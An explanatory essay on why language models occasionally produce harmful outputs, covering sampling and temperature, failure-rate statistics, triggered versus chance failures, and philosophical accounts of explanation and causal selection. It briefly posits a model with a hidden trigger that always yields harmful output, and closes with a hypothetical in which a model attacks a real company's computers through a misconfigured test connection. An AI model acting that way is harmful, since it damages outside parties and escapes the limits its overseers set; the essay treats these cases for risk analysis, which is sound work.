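# Rare harmful outputs of AI models: when they need a causal explanation and when they are expected draws

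## How does a trained model come to produce a rare harmful output?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that undesirable outputs are often common after the first stage, and that the second stage only makes them improbable. A chatbot that has refused 99,999 times to explain how to make chlorine gas may explain it the next time someone asks.

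A rare harmful output may be a malfunction with a cause that an engineer can find and repair. It may also be the kind of improbable result to expect from any system that picks its words partly at random and answers billions of messages. To tell which it is, whoever has to deal with the output needs to know something about how the model picks its words.

### From scores to text

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula, in which uᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature:

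p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next position, and so on until the response ends.

Temperature changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens by the largest factor. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 10, 8 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the third token has a probability of about 1 in 25,000. This rises to about 1 in 200 at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 1 in 500 million at 0.5. The most likely token's probability changes much less, from 88 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 73 per cent at 2 and 98 per cent at 0.5. Users cannot always change the temperature. According to Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, Anthropic's interface for developers accepts only a temperature of 1.0 on models released after Claude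 Opus 4.6.

Some systems also exclude improbable tokens before drawing. Holtzman and colleagues proposed keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, then rescaling those probabilities. They had found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text without such a cut, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together held too much probability. If such tokens held 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one. Harmful responses can still occur after the cut, because a response can be harmful as a whole even when each token was fairly likely given the text before it.

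Even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, the same input often gives different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

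This variation came from the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The same input can therefore give different outputs because of the deliberate random draw or because of small numerical differences that the user can't see or control.

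### Draws that depend on earlier draws

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. This product is tiny for any long response, even an ordinary one. If every token in a 200-token answer had a probability of one half, that exact answer would come up less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. It therefore only makes sense to call an output rare as a member of a class, such as all harmful responses to a given prompt. A *tail event* is an output from a class that has a very low but nonzero probability under the model's distribution.

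In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) define, for any opening stretch of text, the chance that a response beginning that way will end up in such a class. Before the first token, this is the overall chance of harm for the prompt, perhaps 1 in 10,000. After the last token, it is either zero or one. Each token drawn can raise or lower this chance, but its average over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, equals the chance before the draw. A typical harmful answer might depend on one early draw, such as an opening "Sure" where "Sorry" was far likelier, after which the remaining tokens are unsurprising.

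The tokens a model samples early in a response affect the rest because the model conditions on its own text in the same way as on the user's. Holtzman and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, where a few unlikely tokens created a context from which the text did not recover. They saw the same feedback in repetition, where each time a phrase recurred, it became more likely to recur again. Current models are far more capable, but they still generate text one token at a time, conditioning each token on those before it.

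An agent extends the chain. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe the structure for conversations of several turns. Each response is a draw that depends on all the earlier inputs and responses, and each new input depends in turn on what the model has written. With a file system or a website in the user's place, the description fits an agent run. Writing c for what the model receives and x for what it produces,

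P(run) = P(c₁) × P(x₁ | c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁, x₁) × P(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂) × …

Small risks add up along such a chain. If each of 500 steps carried an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the whole run would carry a risk of about 1 in 200. Real steps are not independent, so the total risk is harder to calculate. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file at step 40 takes the remaining 460 steps in a situation that most runs never reach, and its risk there may be much higher than the risk measured in tests of ordinary runs.

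### Query risk, failure rate and scale

The *query risk* of an input c is the probability that the model gives a harmful output to that input:

Q(c) = P(harm given input c)

Angell and colleagues use this term, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity "elicitation probability". A researcher can measure it directly by sending the same input many times and counting the share of harmful outputs. For many requests that a model nearly always refuses, that share is small but above zero. The result also depends on what counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues had an automatic judge score each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A stricter or looser threshold would change Q(c) even if the model stayed the same.

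The *failure rate* is the share of all outputs that are harmful, which is the average of Q(c) over the inputs the model receives:

failure rate = Σ P(c) × Q(c)

A model's failure rate depends on both the model and its users. If a chatbot used mostly for recipes becomes popular among people looking for poisons, its failure rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of harmful outputs. A million queries at a risk of one in a million give one expected harmful output. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Angell and colleagues use these figures in a footnote but mistakenly treat the chance of at least one as equal to the expected number. With a million queries a day, about 37 days in a hundred would pass without a harmful output,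 about 37 would bring exactly one, and about 26 would bring two or more. About six days in a hundred would bring exactly three, which would look alarming even though nothing had changed.

On the largest services, a rare harmful output is practically certain to occur. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

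Testing before release covers far fewer queries than deployment does. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of producing no harmful outputs in a test of 1,000 representative queries. Even for one fixed prompt, Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a risk near 1 in 100,000 may take a million samples, nearly all of them harmless and so uninformative. A first harmful output after release is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed since the tests.

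### Two models with the same failure rate

Take two models, each of which has produced 100 harmful outputs in a million conversations.

In model A, every conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output. Of a million conversations, 100 produced one, and those 100 had nothing in common that the others lacked. In model B, 100 of a million conversations contained the same trigger, such as an unusual string of characters in a document the user pasted in. Model B always produces a harmful output when the trigger is present and never does otherwise.

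| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest query risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Share of conversations with a query risk above one half | None | 1 in 10,000 |

The last two rows correspond to what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. They introduced the second measure for risks that sit in particular queries, where the model misbehaves routinely. They also define an aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query in a whole deployment produces the behaviour:

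1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) × (1 − Q(c₂)) × … × (1 − Q(cₙ))

Aggregate risk can be high even when every Q(c) is tiny. In model A, the aggregate risk over a million conversations is almost 1.

Variation in the count doesn't distinguish the two models either. Model A would produce about 100 harmful outputs in each further million conversations, give or take ten or so. Model B's count would vary in the same way if its users encounter the trigger independently, once in 10,000 conversations on average. Rerunning a conversation that produced a harmful output would distinguish the models, because model B would produce one again every time and model A almost never would.

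The two models need different remedies. A developer who finds the trigger in model B can block it and bring the failure rate to zero. Model A has no trigger, so its developer has to shift the probabilities in all conversations, by further training or perhaps a lower temperature, or filter the model's outputs. Many real cases fall somewhere between A and B, because, as Jones and colleagues observe, risk is often concentrated in the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities.

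A third case looks the same from outside, but the fault is in the serving code, the software that runs the model for its users. The trained model computes the right probabilities, and the faulty code corrupts them before the draw. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations runs on a misconfigured machine, and 1 in 100 of those turns harmful as a result. A million conversations again yield 100 harmful outputs. None of them is a tail event, because they did not come from the model's own distribution, and retraining the model would not fix the problem.

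On 20 February 2024, a fault of this kind caused ChatGPT to give users nonsense rather than harmful output. OpenAI (2024) traced the nonsense to a change meant to improve the user experience. The change had introduced a bug into the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens, and on certain configurations of chips the code picked slightly wrong numbers. OpenAI fixed the bug and confirmed that the incident was over. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines measured also arise in serving, so serving changes some outputs in every deployment. Those differences swap tokens that were almost equally likely, unlike the bug, which inserted tokens that made no sense.

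### Malfunction or expected draw

People respond to rare harmful outputs with two broad attitudes.

The first attitude treats every harmful output as a malfunction and expects somebody to trace its cause. Thinking Machines comes close to this, though it is writing about numerical differences rather than harm. Engineers are tempted to ignore such differences because the system is probabilistic anyway, which Thinking Machines rejects as "defeatism". There are good reasons for this attitude. Training data, training methods and code produced the model's distribution, so even a risk of 1 in 10,000 has causes. If the output came from model B or from a broken machine, the trigger or the bug will also keep doing damage until someone looks for it. And for the gravest risks, as Jones and colleagues say, a single failure can be catastrophic, so a low average failure rate is not very reassuring.

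On the second attitude, such outputs are expected and only their rate matters. Angell and colleagues write that rare unsafe behaviours "will inevitably occur" at the scale of deployment. Dorman and colleagues compare the study of rare outputs to the study of aircraft accident rates and of faults in high-volume manufacturing. Model A supports this view. The conversation that failed carried the same risk as the thousands that went well, so an inquiry into it would find nothing distinctive. An investigator told to name a root cause will probably name something anyway, perhaps an odd phrase in the prompt. The developer then deals with that phrase, and the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000. It would have done more good to work on lowering the rate across all conversations and measure whether it fell.

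Few researchers hold either attitude in its pure form. Dorman and colleagues want to study the properties of rare outputs as well as their frequency, so developers can learn to control these outputs. Jones and colleagues forecast rates partly so developers can patch particular failures before users encounter them.

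## Can a chance event be explained?

Even in model A, where every conversation has the same 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful output, such an output might have an explanation. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can explain the outcome of a coin toss or the decay of an atom, and what an investigator can claim about the output depends on which of their answers the investigator accepts.

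### Does an explanation have to make the event probable?

Carl Hempel argued in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. One of his examples is John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin doesn't always work, so nobody could have deduced that Jones would recover. But it cures a high percentage of such infections, which made his recovery "practically certain". In this kind of explanation, which Hempel called inductive-statistical, a statistical law and the facts of the case together give the event a probability close to 1.

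By this standard the harmful output from model A has no explanation, because nothing known beforehand gave it a probability above 0.0001. The investigator could explain any of the harmless outputs, and could also explain why a million conversations included some harmful ones, since the chance of getting none is below 1 in 10⁴³. *Probable Explanation* (Mellor, 1976) also holds that an explanation must make what it explains probable, and gives a similar example. A coin's fairness explains why ten tosses include some tails, because it makes that result very likely.

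Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher of science, objected that in chance processes "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome": the process is random and follows a certain law. Peter Railton, in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), quotes this remark and supports it with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black. It would be strange if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Hempel's standard also rules out explaining why the wheel halted at any particular red stop, since each has a chance of only 1 in 100. Likewise, if low probability ruled out explanation, nobody could explain why a chatbot wrote the exact words of even an ordinary long answer.

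Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can act as if they were certain, and accepted that Hempel's kind of argument explains them. Railton sees no reason for the exception, because tiny chances are part of how things happen, even if it is sensible to ignore them when making a decision.

### Factors that change the probability

High probability isn't sufficient for an explanation either. Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, imagines that John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as almost everyone who takes it does. This fits Hempel's pattern, but the vitamin doesn't explain his recovery, because almost everyone who doesn't take it also recovers within a week.

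Salmon concluded that an explanation should cite the factors that change an event's probability, whether they raise or lower it. To explain why a member of some class has a property, we divide the class into groups until no further factor would change the probability of the property within any group. We then give the probability for each group and identify the group the member belongs to.

In one of Salmon's examples, a game uses two bent pennies equally often. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If a toss comes up heads and we learn that it was made with the second penny, the probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Salmon still counts this as an explanation, because we now know everything that bears on the outcome.

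For model B, Salmon's method divides the conversations into those with the trigger, where the probability of harm is 1, and those without it, where it is 0. For model A, no factor changes the probability of harm, so the investigator can say that such an output happens once in 10,000 conversations and that no further explanation exists. This is a strong claim, because failing to find a relevant factor doesn't prove that there is none.

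An investigator who suspects that an odd phrase causes harmful outputs can also test it with Salmon's method. Suppose the phrase occurs in 200,000 of a million conversations and 20 of those turn harmful. That is 1 in 10,000, the same rate as in conversations without the phrase, so the phrase, like the vitamin C, doesn't explain the outcome.

### The mechanism behind the probability

Railton's main example is a uranium-238 atom that emits an alpha particle. Such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one decays in a given second is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷. Under classical physics, the particle has too little energy to escape the nucleus. Under quantum mechanics, it has a small probability of escaping, which physicists can calculate. Railton's explanation of the decay has three parts: a derivation of the probability law from the theory, an inference from that law that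 this atom had a particular probability of decaying, and a note that it did decay.

Applied to model A, the explanation would run as follows:

1. The model's weights and the sampling software give any input of this kind a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful output.
2. The user sent an input of this kind.
3. The conversation therefore had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful output.
4. The output was harmful.

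The first line needs more than a measured rate. Railton points out that we can predict bad weather from a falling barometer, and even trace both to falling air pressure, without understanding how the pressure changes the weather. Similarly, an investigator who has only counted harmful outputs can predict how often they will occur without understanding what produces them. Engineers know exactly how scores become probabilities and how the software draws a token, but they know far less about why the weights gave a dangerous token its score.

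The first line must also be true of each conversation. Railton imagines discovering that uranium-238 comes in two types with different decay rates. The old law, which gave every atom the same average rate, would still predict the number of decays in a large sample, but it would be false of every atom. Similarly, "each conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance" predicts the right number of harmful outputs for model B but is false of every conversation with it. Hempel would judge an explanation by what we knew when we gave it. Railton requires it to be true, which suits incident reports better, because a developer who wrongly believes that risk is spread evenly won't look for the trigger.

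Railton, Salmon and Jeffrey popularized the view that an account of a chance process explains its likely and unlikely results equally well. Michael Strevens argues in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000) that the practice of statistical physics counts against this view. Physicists explain why a gas spreads through a box by showing that almost any motion of its molecules would spread it. They would find the same theory a much less satisfying explanation if all the gas gathered in one corner. If Strevens is right, model A's distribution explains the roughly 100 harmful outputs in a million conversations better than it explains any one of them. The investigator can accept that and still report all four lines about the single output.

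### Why this output rather than a harmless one?

"Why did the model write this?" can be a request for two kinds of information. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, meaning everything that led up to it. Any useful part of that history can answer a plain why-question. A contrastive why-question is about why one thing happened rather than another, so the answer has to give a difference between the actual history and the one the alternative would have had. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, because it would have been a cause of going to Oxford too.

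A chance event has a causal history, so Lewis thinks we can explain why it happened. But we can't explain why a chance process gave one result rather than another, because everything up to that point would have been the same either way. This holds however likely the result was. If we can't explain why model A gave a harmful answer rather than a refusal in one conversation, we also can't explain why it gave a refusal rather than a harmful answer in the other 9,999.

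A response consists of many draws, so the explanation depends on where the comparison between a harmful answer and a refusal starts. If the harmful answer depended on an unlikely opening "Sure", that word helps explain why the model didn't refuse. But nothing in the prompt or the model's calculations explains why the software drew "Sure" rather than "Sorry". An investigator can often trace a harmful output back to one such draw, but no further.

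Lewis also counts ruling out causes as a way of explaining. If someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot. An incident report that reads "we found no trigger, and the same prompt fails about once in 10,000 attempts" is informative in the same way, provided someone actually looked for a trigger.

### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

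Epidemiologists ask separately why one person fell ill and why a population has the rate of illness it has. According to *Historical perspective*, an essay on the social causes of disease, the epidemiologist Leonard Syme taught students to ask both why one group has a higher rate than another and why one member of a group gets sick while another doesn't. In his 1985 paper "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations", the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the causes of a population's rate "causes of incidence" and the causes of individual illness "causes of cases".

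The reason some people get a disease and others don't can be completely different from the reason the disease is common. Rose imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find no difference in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would still be why the country had so much lung cancer.

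In model A, the training and the temperature setting are like the cigarettes. They are the same in every conversation, so comparing harmful conversations with harmless ones will never reveal their effect. Comparing model A with another model, or with itself at another temperature, could. There is therefore a contrastive explanation for why model A fails once in 10,000 conversations rather than once in a million, even if there is none for why one conversation failed rather than another. For example, the developer's safety training might have contained few examples of a certain kind of request.

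Whatever causes the rate of harmful outputs is also a cause of each one, at least by Lewis's standard. He counts something as a cause of a chance event if the event would have been much less probable without it. If better training would have cut the risk to one in a million, the poor training was a cause of every harmful output that followed, although it doesn't explain why one user received a harmful output and another didn't.

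According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose used the distinction to argue that lowering everyone's risk a little could often prevent more cases than treating the people at highest risk, because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations each have a 1 in 100 risk of a harmful output, and the rest each have a 1 in 10,000 risk. The higher-risk conversations produce about 10 harmful outputs and the rest about 100. Blocking every higher-risk conversation would prevent about 10 harmful outputs, while halving the risk in all conversations would prevent about 55.

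Rose also warned that a measure applied to everyone exposes everyone to its side effects, though few will benefit. Extra safety training could likewise lead a model to refuse legitimate requests more often, which would make it less useful to the 9,999 users in 10,000 whose conversations would have gone well anyway.

### Cancer and "bad luck"

A dispute among cancer researchers shows how easily a finding about rates can be mistaken for a claim about individual cases. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer, asking whether some tissues get cancer far more often than others because their stem cells divide more often. Each division can introduce random copying errors into the DNA. Little and colleagues report in *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* (2016) that the correlation between lifetime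 cancer risk and the number of divisions was 0.804. Squaring it gives 0.646, so the number of divisions accounted statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in risk between cancer types. Tomasetti and Vogelstein attributed this share to "bad luck".

Many people took Tomasetti and Vogelstein to mean that two-thirds of cancers are due to bad luck. The correlation between stem cell divisions and cancer risk can't show that. Suppose pollution doubled the risk of every type of cancer. Half of all cancers would then be due to pollution, but the correlation would still be 0.804, because doubling every risk leaves the relative differences between them unchanged. In their reply to Little and colleagues, *On the slope of the regression between stem cell divisions and cancer risk*, Tomasetti and Vogelstein said they had explained why risk varies among tissues and had never suggested that most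 cancers arise by chance.

Another objection came from Tarabichi, Detours and colleagues (2016), who showed in *A research note regarding "Variation in cancer risk among tissues"* that the calculation for the main type of liver cancer had overlooked a large group of cases that vaccination can prevent. The calculation used average American rates, which hid the people at special risk. *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Cancer Incidences* (2018) tested whether the number of cell divisions also predicts how cancer risk changes with age. For most tissues, risk rose much more steeply with the number of divisions than the comparison between tissues had implied. This counts against treating the number of divisions as the whole cause.

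A developer could make the same mistake about a model. Suppose tasks with longer outputs fail more often, and length accounts for two-thirds of the variation in failure rates between tasks. This would not show that two-thirds of failures come from the number of random draws and that nobody could have prevented them. Better training might halve the risk on every task, and an average across users might hide a small group whose documents contain a trigger.

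### Does the seed explain the output?

The discussion so far has treated the model's draws as chance events, but computers usually draw tokens with pseudo-random numbers, which an algorithm calculates from a starting number called the seed. With the same input, seed and arithmetic, the model will produce the same output every time. Together, these therefore seem to have determined whether model A would write "Sure" or "Sorry".

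Railton would accept the objection. He writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance", and he applies this to ordinary gambling devices if their results depend on tiny differences in their starting conditions. On his view, the four-line explanation of model A's output would fail unless the software used a truly random source, such as a quantum device. But it would be odd if the best explanation of a harmful output depended on which random number generator the company used, since users and developers would see no difference. Other philosophers allow for objective probabilities in deterministic systems. Jenann Ismael, in *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011), argues that we need such probabilities in explanations whenever our knowledge of a system's exact state is limited.

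Citing the seed does answer Lewis's contrastive question. The output was harmful rather than harmless because the seed was, say, 48,213, and with most other seeds the model would have refused. But this answer is of little use beyond the one conversation. A generator with 32-bit seeds has about 4.3 billion possible seeds. For a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful output, about 430,000 of them lead to one. An unrelated prompt with the same risk would have a different set of about 430,000. Across all conversations, seed 48,213 is no more dangerous than any other, so by Salmon's test it is irrelevant to the failure rate, and banning it would not lower that rate.

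An exception would be a bug that gave every conversation the same seed. Everyone who sent that prompt would then get the same harmful answer. The shared seed would explain why a 1 in 10,000 event kept happening, and fixing the bug would stop the repetition.

Holding the random numbers fixed can also help an investigator to test other suspected causes. Chatzi and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), describe a sampler that adds a random number gᵢ to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

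token = the i with the largest uᵢ / T + gᵢ

Here uᵢ is the score and T is the temperature. If the random numbers gᵢ come from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, each token comes up with exactly its softmax probability. An investigator can then change the prompt or the model, keep every gᵢ the same, and see what the output would have been. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the software draws A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, the same random numbers will give A again.

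*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from changing something and drawing again with new random numbers. It also gives a method for working backwards from a finished text to random numbers that could have produced it, so an investigator can use the technique even if the original numbers were never recorded.

When an output is rare, it matters a great deal whether an investigator tests a suspected cause with fresh random numbers or the original ones. Suppose model A wrote "Sure" in response to a prompt containing an odd phrase, and the investigator deletes the phrase and runs the model again. With fresh random numbers, the output will almost certainly be harmless, but it would almost certainly have been harmless with the phrase left in, so the result is little evidence that the phrase was to blame. With the original random numbers, the model will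 write "Sure" again if the deletion doesn't change the probabilities. If the deletion cuts the probability of "Sure" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and "Sure" and "Sorry" are the only options, the original random numbers will give "Sorry" in nine cases out of ten.

Such results depend partly on how the sampler works. Many programs draw a single random number between 0 and 1, then go down a list of tokens, adding up their probabilities, and choose the token at which the total exceeds that number. If the list starts with A at 0.6, a draw of 0.65 gives B. If it starts with B at 0.4, the same draw gives A. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they alone don't determine what the same draw would have produced after a change.

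*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out another limitation. Inferring the random numbers from the text always raises the probability of the token that the model actually produced, which can mislead when the change alters what that token means. If a model answered "Yes" to "Is this mixture safe?", the inferred numbers will also make "Yes" more likely for "Is this mixture dangerous?", although that is the opposite answer.

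## Why do people pick out the abnormal factor as the cause?

A fire needs oxygen, fuel and a spark, but people say that the spark caused it and rarely mention the oxygen. They name one or two of the factors behind an event as its causes and treat the rest as background, a habit philosophers call *causal selection*.

An investigator who names the root cause of a harmful output also has to choose among the factors it depended on, which include the user's prompt, the model's weights, the sampling software, the random draw and the electricity supply. If an incident report listed all of these as equals, its readers would not know what to fix.

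Many philosophers have treated the practice of picking out one factor as the cause as a distraction. John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call only one of them the cause. Lewis wrote in a 1973 paper that he had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination". On their view, oxygen is as much a cause of a fire as the spark is.

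### Imagining something more normal

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that people's causal judgments depend on how normal each condition is. Air nearly always contains oxygen, so people treat the oxygen as a background condition rather than a cause.

In their norm theory of 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller offered a possible reason why normality matters. They observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional in the events that led to it and leave the routine parts alone. In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car on the way home. In one version he had left work early and taken his usual route. In the other he had left at the usual time and taken a scenic route. The readers then completed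 a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read the first version tended to wish that he had left at his usual time, and those who read the second that he had taken his usual route. In both versions, changing either the time or the route would have saved him.

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) explains causal selection by the alternatives people imagine. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place. If the outcome would then have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause. They may never imagine an abnormal replacement for a normal event, so they don't call the normal event a cause, even if the outcome depended on it just as much.

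Their main example comes from an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. The assistants usually do take pens, but so do the professors, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

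Each participant read this story and rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem." The problem depended equally on both people, and both had done something common, but only the professor had broken a rule.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) gives the professor a higher average, equivalent to 6.2 on the same scale. It also describes a repetition of the experiment by other researchers, in which participants rated the professor 4.05 and the assistant 2.51 on average. When those researchers changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing in both stories, and each participant rated only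 one person. People therefore seem to judge a possible cause partly by comparing it with the others.

### Ranking causes by their alternatives

Halpern, a computer scientist, and Hitchcock, a philosopher, turned these ideas into a formal account with three parts.

They start with *structural equations*, which state how each variable depends on others. In the pen story, let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen and 0 if not, let A be the same for the assistant, and let N be 1 if the receptionist has no pen when she needs one. Then

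N = min(P, A)

In the story, P and A are both 1, so N is 1. To see what would have happened if the professor had left the pens alone, we set P to 0 and leave A at 1, which makes N equal 0. Setting A to 0 instead gives the same result. The professor and the assistant therefore have the same role in the equation, as they would in Mill's and Lewis's accounts.

The next step is a *normality ordering*, which ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. A world is a list of values for the variables, such as "P = 0, A = 1, N = 0". The ordering can leave two worlds unranked if nobody has good grounds for comparing them. The world in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than the world in which only the professor does, because the department's policy allows the assistant to take one.

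The last part grades the causes. A *witness* for a cause is a world in which that cause is different and, as a result, so is the outcome. The professor's witness is the world in which only the assistant takes a pen, and the assistant's is the world in which only the professor does. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, and the more normal a cause's best witness is, the more willing people should be to call it a cause. The professor's witness is more normal than the assistant's, so people should be more willing to call him a cause.

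The same method distinguishes the lit match from the oxygen. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no lit match, which is normal. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is less normal than a fire, so the oxygen doesn't qualify as a cause at all. But if the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen does qualify.

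Halpern and Hitchcock added the ordering because two situations can have equations of the same form and still call for different verdicts. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started a fire. People call both of them causes. Now suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. But most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. To show that it made a difference, we would have to imagine a world with poison and no antidote. Poison in coffee is abnormal, but so is antidote in coffee, so we can't say that this world is at least as normal as the actual one, and the antidote therefore has no witness that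 counts. A filter that scans a chatbot's answer for dangerous instructions is in the same position when the model has already refused.

The ordering also affects whether people count something that didn't happen as a cause. If a homeowner goes away in hot weather and her flowers die, some philosophers say they died because her neighbour didn't water them, some disagree, and others say it depends on whether the neighbour had promised to. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each answer with the same equation and a different ordering. Similarly, it is natural to say "the harmful output got through because there was no filter" if the developer had promised a filter, and much less natural if nobody had expected one.

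Grading also explains why causes seem to weaken with distance. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a match ignites some rum, the fire destroys a ship, the insurer loses a fortune, and an unstable insurance executive kills himself. The match led to his death only because the rum was near it, other flammable material was near the rum, the ship was insured and the executive was in a fragile state. The insurer's loss led to his death under only the last of these unusual conditions, so the loss has a more normal witness and is a better cause. An agent's early mistake may likewise seem a poor candidate for the cause of a disaster 400 steps later if many unusual things had to happen in between.

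What counts as normal depends on people's values and rules, so one might object that it has no place in causation, which should be a fact about the world. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective and that anyone can test them by changing one factor and observing the others. Values affect which factor people choose as the cause. Two investigators can therefore agree about everything an experiment could show and still name different causes, because they disagree about what is normal. They can settle the dispute by arguing about the standards, but not by collecting more data on the incident.

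### A formula for causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a formula for how strongly people judge a factor to be a cause. They suppose that people imagine the situation repeatedly, and imagine normal things more often than abnormal ones. P(A) is how often people imagine factor A being present, so it is higher if A is common or is as it should be.

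Each time, one of two things happens:

1. If the imagined situation lacks A, the person keeps everything else as it really was and checks whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether A was necessary.
2. If the imagined situation includes A, the person imagines everything else afresh and checks whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether A is enough to bring about the outcome when other things vary.

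A's causal strength is the share of these checks that succeed:

strength of A = (1 − P(A)) × necessity + P(A) × sufficiency

Suppose the outcome requires both A and another factor, B. Taking A away always prevents the outcome, so A's necessity is 1. Adding A produces the outcome only when B is also present, so its sufficiency is P(B). The formula becomes

strength of A = (1 − P(A)) + P(A) × P(B)

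Take an incident in which a model attacks a real company's computers during a security test. The test should have been sealed off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured a connection, which happens in 1 test in 100. The model also had to make a harmful choice, which it does in 30 tests in 100. The attack needed both. If we use these frequencies for P, and assume that the two factors are independent, the strengths are

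connection: (1 − 0.01) + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993

harmful choice: (1 − 0.3) + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703

Of 1,000 imagined tests, 990 have no misconfigured connection and so no attack. In three of the other ten, the model makes the harmful choice and the attack goes ahead. That makes 993 successful checks for the connection. The same count for the harmful choice is 703, from the 700 tests without that choice and the same three attacks. The formula therefore predicts that people will more readily say that the connection caused the incident than that the model did.

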